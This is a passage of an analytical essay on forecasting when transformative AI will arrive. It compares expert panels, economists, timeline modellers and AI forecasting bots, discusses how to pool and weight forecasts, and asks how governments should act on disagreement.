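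The institute asked in this roundabout way so that it could score the forecasts. People may still be arguing in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count votes. Its researcher Ezra Karger added that a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still provide useful information by predicting what his colleagues will say. titotal accepts the need for questions that can be scored but wants the institute to also ask people directly what they believe, which seems right. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and nobody knows how many others did, so the 23% is now hard to interpret either as a probability or as a predicted share of votes. The institute has corrected the wording of its report.

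This affects the AGI forecast much less. The institute asked for the probability that a majority would agree, not the size of the vote, and the panel's mistakes matter less when that probability is high. With the same error rates as above, an expert who gave AGI an 80% chance would report 76%. An odder problem is that the institute planned to run the panel for three years, so there will be no 2050 vote to check the forecast against unless someone keeps the panel going for decades.

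### Economists

Economists specialise in how a working system goes on to change society, which is the part builders know least about. A Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper by Karger and colleagues analyses forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, superforecasters and members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, whereas AI researchers typically spent 16 minutes on the 2023 survey that produced the date of 2047. Experts earned $100 an hour, but only 147 of the 4,866 the team contacted (3%) finished such a long survey. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those who didn't, and the team weighted the economists' answers to correct for some of this.

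Respondents first gave odds for three levels of AI ability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as they do them. Economists gave these scenarios 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0% on average. (The question was which scenario a panel of experts would choose, so titotal's worry about the panel's mistakes applies here too.)

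They then forecast the US economy, first with no assumption about AI and then for each scenario. These are the median forecasts of annual growth in the late 2040s:

| Group | No assumption about AI | Rapid AI progress by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

An economy that grows by 2.5% a year doubles in 28 years, and one that grows by 3.5% doubles in 20. At 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth in Karnofsky's sources, it would double in less than three. Even when economists were told to imagine machines that beat people at most tasks, their median forecast was for growth that had precedents in the decades after the Second World War. They did expect a large effect on work. In the rapid scenario, they expected the share of adults who have or want a job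 to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of that fall to AI.

Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that economists disagree about growth mostly because they disagree about how capable AI will be, rather than about what capable AI would do to the economy. Much of the published theory fits his view. Daron Acemoglu assumes that AI will soon take over only a few valuable tasks, and calculates that it will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Anton Korinek models an economy that already has AGI and gets productivity growth of more than 18% a year.

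Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts within each scenario, so they could separate disagreement about how likely each scenario is from disagreement about how fast the economy would grow in it. They found that the second was larger. For example, suppose two economists both expect growth of 3.5% with rapid AI and 2.3% without it, but one gives rapid AI a 10% chance and the other 30%. Their overall forecasts will be 2.42% and 2.66%, about a quarter of a percentage point apart. Now suppose both give rapid AI a 14% chance and still expect 2.3% growth without it, but one expects 3% growth with it and the other 10%. Their forecasts will be about 2.4% and 3.4%, a full point apart, even though they agree on how likely rapid AI is.

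This is good evidence for Karnofsky's premise that the arrival of transformative AI depends on more than building it. It is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the scenarios stop in 2030 and the growth forecasts run to 2050. Two people who picture the same AI in 2030 can still disagree about what AI will be able to do in 2045, and in the study that would appear as a disagreement about economics.

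The economists' caution may also come from the cases they know. They justified their forecasts with historical growth rates, slow adoption, ageing populations and the usual pattern of technologies like electricity. Those technologies couldn't do research or help companies install them. If AI can do both, the past is a poor guide, and the economists could make the same kind of mistake as the energy forecasters who kept expecting solar installations to level off.

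### People who model timelines full time

Modellers write down the assumptions behind a forecast date, so critics can change one and see how the date moves. The AI Futures Project does this more publicly than anyone else, and its update of 10 November 2026 shows the method's strengths and limits.

The main new evidence was a report by METR on Anthropic. As Lifland and colleagues describe it, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, but wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

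They then estimated in several ways when AI would be able to replace the best human AI researchers:

- Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027.
- Extending the speed-ups that staff reported gave mid-2028.
- Running their old model many times and keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate gave February 2027.

These results support their forecast of 2027. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

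The February date deserves the most suspicion. When something happens that a model called very unlikely, one possibility is that a rare run of the model came true, and another is that the model is wrong. Suppose a reader had been 80% sure the model was sound, and thought a better one would have given the speed-up a 30% chance. Afterwards her confidence in the old model should be

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.04}{0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.3} \approx 35\%$$

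so she shouldn't put much weight on its surviving runs. Lifland and colleagues know this, and spend part of the update looking for what went wrong. They reached no firm conclusion.

The critic Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings but changed his mind within weeks. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, he argues that Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. He also doubts the most dramatic evidence, an informal emoji poll in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them 12 times as fast. He calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade-off, the median answer was 40% of the team, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

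The OpenAI comparison is a little unfair, because those researchers were choosing between the newest AI and an older model, GPT-5.2, not between AI and no AI. Tadepalli's most important objection doesn't depend on that comparison. METR measured how fast AI is speeding up AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from automated AI research to AI that is better than experts at everything else. METR's report has no evidence about that step.

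### Four years, thirteen years and forty

Studying the question for longer doesn't make people agree. In 2023 Habryka hosted a written dialogue between three people who had each spent at least hundreds of hours on it, and asked when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people were then doing entirely remotely. The median answers were:

| Forecaster | Employer in 2023 | Years away |
|---|---|---|
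| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | 4 |
| Ajeya Cotra | Open Philanthropy | 13 |
| Ege Erdil | Epoch AI | 40 |

Kokotajlo and Cotra used the same kind of model, which estimates how much computing power AGI would need and when someone will have it. Kokotajlo thought AGI would probably arrive while companies could still expand their computing power quickly by buying existing chips. Cotra thought it would more likely come later, after growth had slowed to the pace at which the industry could build new chip factories, and she expected more trouble turning clever models into useful workers. Erdil gave this kind of model a 50% chance of capturing most of what mattered. If it didn't, he saw no other clear route to AGI and so expected a much longer wait. He also generally distrusted arguments with wild conclusions, but Kokotajlo considered that distrust a poor guide to the truth.

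In 2023, Erdil's median for the automation of remote jobs was 2063. His median for the full automation of labour, which is harder, is now 2040, so he has moved more than twenty years towards the other two. The modellers at the AI Futures Project also change their dates often. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between January and April this year. Frequent revision is a good habit in a forecaster, but it is a reason not to build a ten-year plan around the latest date.

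### A small circle

The most common complaint about the modellers is that they are few, similar and self-selected. Someone who concludes that AGI is a century away is unlikely to make a career of forecasting it. The modellers also read each other's work, and some move between the same few organisations.

Karnofsky's essay is also open to this complaint, because many of its sources came from his own organisation, where Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, also worked. Outside specialists reviewed most of the reports, but Karnofsky notes that two had no outside review, one extrapolating the history of economic growth and one on past AI hype. Another report, which was reviewed, drew heavily on the economic growth report. Karnofsky also says that he and his colleagues did everything they could to find out that they were wrong, and that he came out of the process believing the idea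 more strongly. This is a little worrying, because one would expect the same result whether the idea was true or the people looking for the flaw were the wrong people to find it.

The forecasts in the 2023 dialogue differed by as much as 36 years, which makes it harder to accuse this circle of groupthink about the date. Their methods were more alike. Kokotajlo said that he had considered about half a dozen kinds of model in 2020 and made Cotra's his starting point, particularly a later version that Tom Davidson had expanded. Erdil had also been working on versions of Davidson's model. A mistake in the basic idea that computing power drives progress would have affected all three forecasts, though Erdil's the least.

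### AI systems that forecast

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary model such as Claude or ChatGPT inside a program that leads it through a long research process (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). Metaculus has been testing these systems by comparing the pooled forecasts of the ten best bots with those of ten of its professional forecasters. A score of zero means a tie. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −1.25 by spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports −0.26 in the latest comparison, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. The best individual people are still ahead, and four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

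In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) changes his mind about language models, having written a year earlier that they couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but Metaculus's scores support his new view.

AI forecasters are also cheap and fast. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, whereas a ministry could ask an AI a thousand related questions in an afternoon. It could also test how much the forecast date depends on one piece of evidence, such as METR's report, by asking the questions twice, once with a file on AI progress that includes the report and once with the report removed. The same test doesn't work on people who have already read the report, because they can't forget it.

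Nobody has shown that AI models' forecasting accuracy extends to questions like when transformative AI will arrive. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks the models now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, but says researchers still need to learn how quickly their accuracy falls on other kinds. One of his examples is the conditional question, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Forecasting what capable AI would do to the economy is a much harder conditional question. AI companies also train these models on text that includes other people's timelines, so an AI's date for AGI may largely repeat what others have written.

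### Combining the answers

Suppose a government asks two people for the chance of AGI by 2035, and one says 10% and the other 60%. The simplest way to combine these forecasts is to average them, which gives 35%.

Another way is to average the odds, by multiplying them and taking the square root (the geometric mean). A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11, and 60% is odds of 1.5. So the pooled odds are

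$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{0.6}{0.4}} \approx 0.41$$

and the probability is $0.41 / 1.41$, or about 29%.

The second method gives the same result whether new evidence is taken into account before or after the forecasts are combined. Suppose news arrives that is three times as likely if AGI is coming by 2035 as if it isn't. The government gets 55% whether both people revise their forecasts before it pools the odds, or it pools the odds first and then revises the result. With simple averaging, it gets 53% if they revise first and 62% if it averages first.

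The weakness of the geometric mean is that one overconfident person can dominate the result. If the sceptic had said 0.1% instead of 10%, simple averaging would give 30% and the geometric mean about 4%. The lower figure is reasonable if the sceptic has good grounds for his forecast, but dangerous if he doesn't. Simple averaging is probably safer for AI timelines, where nobody has much evidence to justify extreme confidence.

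Whole timelines can be pooled by averaging either the forecasters' dates or their probabilities. If one forecaster is sure AGI will arrive within two years of 2030 and another is sure it will arrive within two years of 2060, averaging their dates gives 2045, give or take two years, which both would call absurd. Averaging their probabilities instead gives a curve with peaks around 2030 and 2060. Karger and colleagues used both approaches for economic growth. For their main results they took the median forecast at each percentile, because some evidence suggests this is more accurate, and they averaged the probabilities when they wanted to show disagreement. Someone planning for AI needs to see the two peaks at least as much as the averaged date, since preparing for 2045 would be wrong whichever forecaster is right.

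Adding more forecasters doesn't always help either. Metaculus found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the ten best.

### When ten opinions count as two

Pooling helps less when forecasters tend to make the same mistakes. When $n$ equally good forecasters have errors with a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair, their average is only as accurate as that of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

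independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth 1.8 and a thousand are worth just under 2.

November 2026 was a good example of how the correlation arises. After METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines, and so did Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists others who did the same, including Patel. They had all read the same document, though a newspaper reader could easily have thought that half a dozen experts had independently decided AI was coming sooner. If Tadepalli is right about the report's weaknesses, they are all wrong for the same reason. Davidson's ideas also appear twice, because one of the methods in the AI Futures Project's update is a simple model of his.

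They weren't necessarily wrong to react, because everyone who reads good new evidence should change their mind. But METR's report should then count once, and each further opinion should count only for what it adds, such as a better reading of the figures. Mowshowitz, for instance, accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance of AI that can take over AI research in 2027 below 50%. He also thinks many people were reacting late to things Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

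Studies that seem separate can overlap too. Karger and the superforecaster Dan Mayland both work on LEAP and the economists' study, and the two projects use very similar scenarios. If the scenarios nudge people towards expecting fast progress, they will do so in both studies. One of the panel's critics argues that they might, because even the "slow" scenario has robots loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030.

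Better than averaging everybody's headline date is to ask each person about the part they know and put the parts together. Suppose an engineer gives AGI a 50% chance by 2035, and an economist thinks AGI would have a 20% chance of transforming society within five years. If there is also a 2% chance that AI transforms society by 2040 without AGI by 2035, the chance of transformative AI by 2040 is

$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 11\%$$

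Another forecaster might think AGI by 2035 is only half as likely, at 25%, but give it a 60% chance of transforming society by 2040. With the same 2% chance of transformation if AGI doesn't arrive by 2035, her overall forecast would be 16.5%. She expects AGI later than the first forecaster but thinks transformation by 2040 is more likely, the opposite of what their AGI dates alone would suggest.

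### Whether to wait for agreement

Karnofsky imagined a sceptic who finds all of this too wild, suspects self-delusion, and doesn't trust himself to judge the arguments. The sceptic also notices that the people making them are few and alike. He asks Karnofsky to come back when there is a mature field, with hundreds or thousands of experts who criticise each other and have reached a consensus like the one on climate change.

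Karnofsky sympathised with everything except the last step. He replied that transformative AI might arrive before such a field does, and that making the idea better known is the best way to find its flaws. He also objected to the sceptic's rule of waiting for a consensus. When he worked at GiveWell, people told him that a charity evaluator which always demanded randomised trials would miss some of the best opportunities to do good. He thinks that someone who always demands a consensus has the same problem and can never be early to anything important, so he accepts "some risk of self-delusion and insularity".

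That reply is the weakest, because any insular group could use it. People convinced that a comet will hit the Earth in 2040 could also say there is no time to wait for astronomers to agree. As a safeguard, Karnofsky says people should first investigate as far as is practical, and act only if they find no flaw other than the lack of consensus. But an insular group will tend to investigate in an insular way and so find no flaw.

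Five years later, the reply about publicity has partly come true. The idea became influential, and critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor raised serious objections, but they haven't produced a consensus against it. LEAP's experts, most of whom have never worked with Karnofsky, now give about a one in three chance that by 2040 AI will matter as much as agriculture did. His forecast of a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 is no longer held only by a small circle, although a forecast of 2027 still is.

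How much agreement a government needs depends on what it wants to do. If a measure costs \$1 billion and would prevent \$20 billion of harm should AGI arrive by 2035, it is worth paying for at any probability above 5%. The two forecasters who gave that arrival date a 10% and a 60% chance should both support the measure, so the government doesn't need to decide between them. If the measure costs \$8 billion, the threshold is 40%, and the disagreement matters because only the forecaster who gave 60% should support it.

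The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues recommends preparing for a range of futures, which means looking first for cheaper measures. Mowshowitz, whose views are much closer to those of the short-timelines camp, gives similar advice. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when nothing dramatic happens in 2027. For instance, a labour ministry could design an emergency income scheme now and start paying for it only if employment begins to fall faster than an ageing population would explain.

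That wouldn't satisfy Lifland and colleagues, who expect the decisive step to happen inside a company before it shows up in any employment statistics. They want governments and companies to pause or greatly slow the most advanced AI development now. If they are wrong, a long pause would needlessly delay new medicines and other benefits of the technology. Whether to pause depends on both the size of the danger and its probability, so for this decision a government can't avoid choosing between the forecasters.
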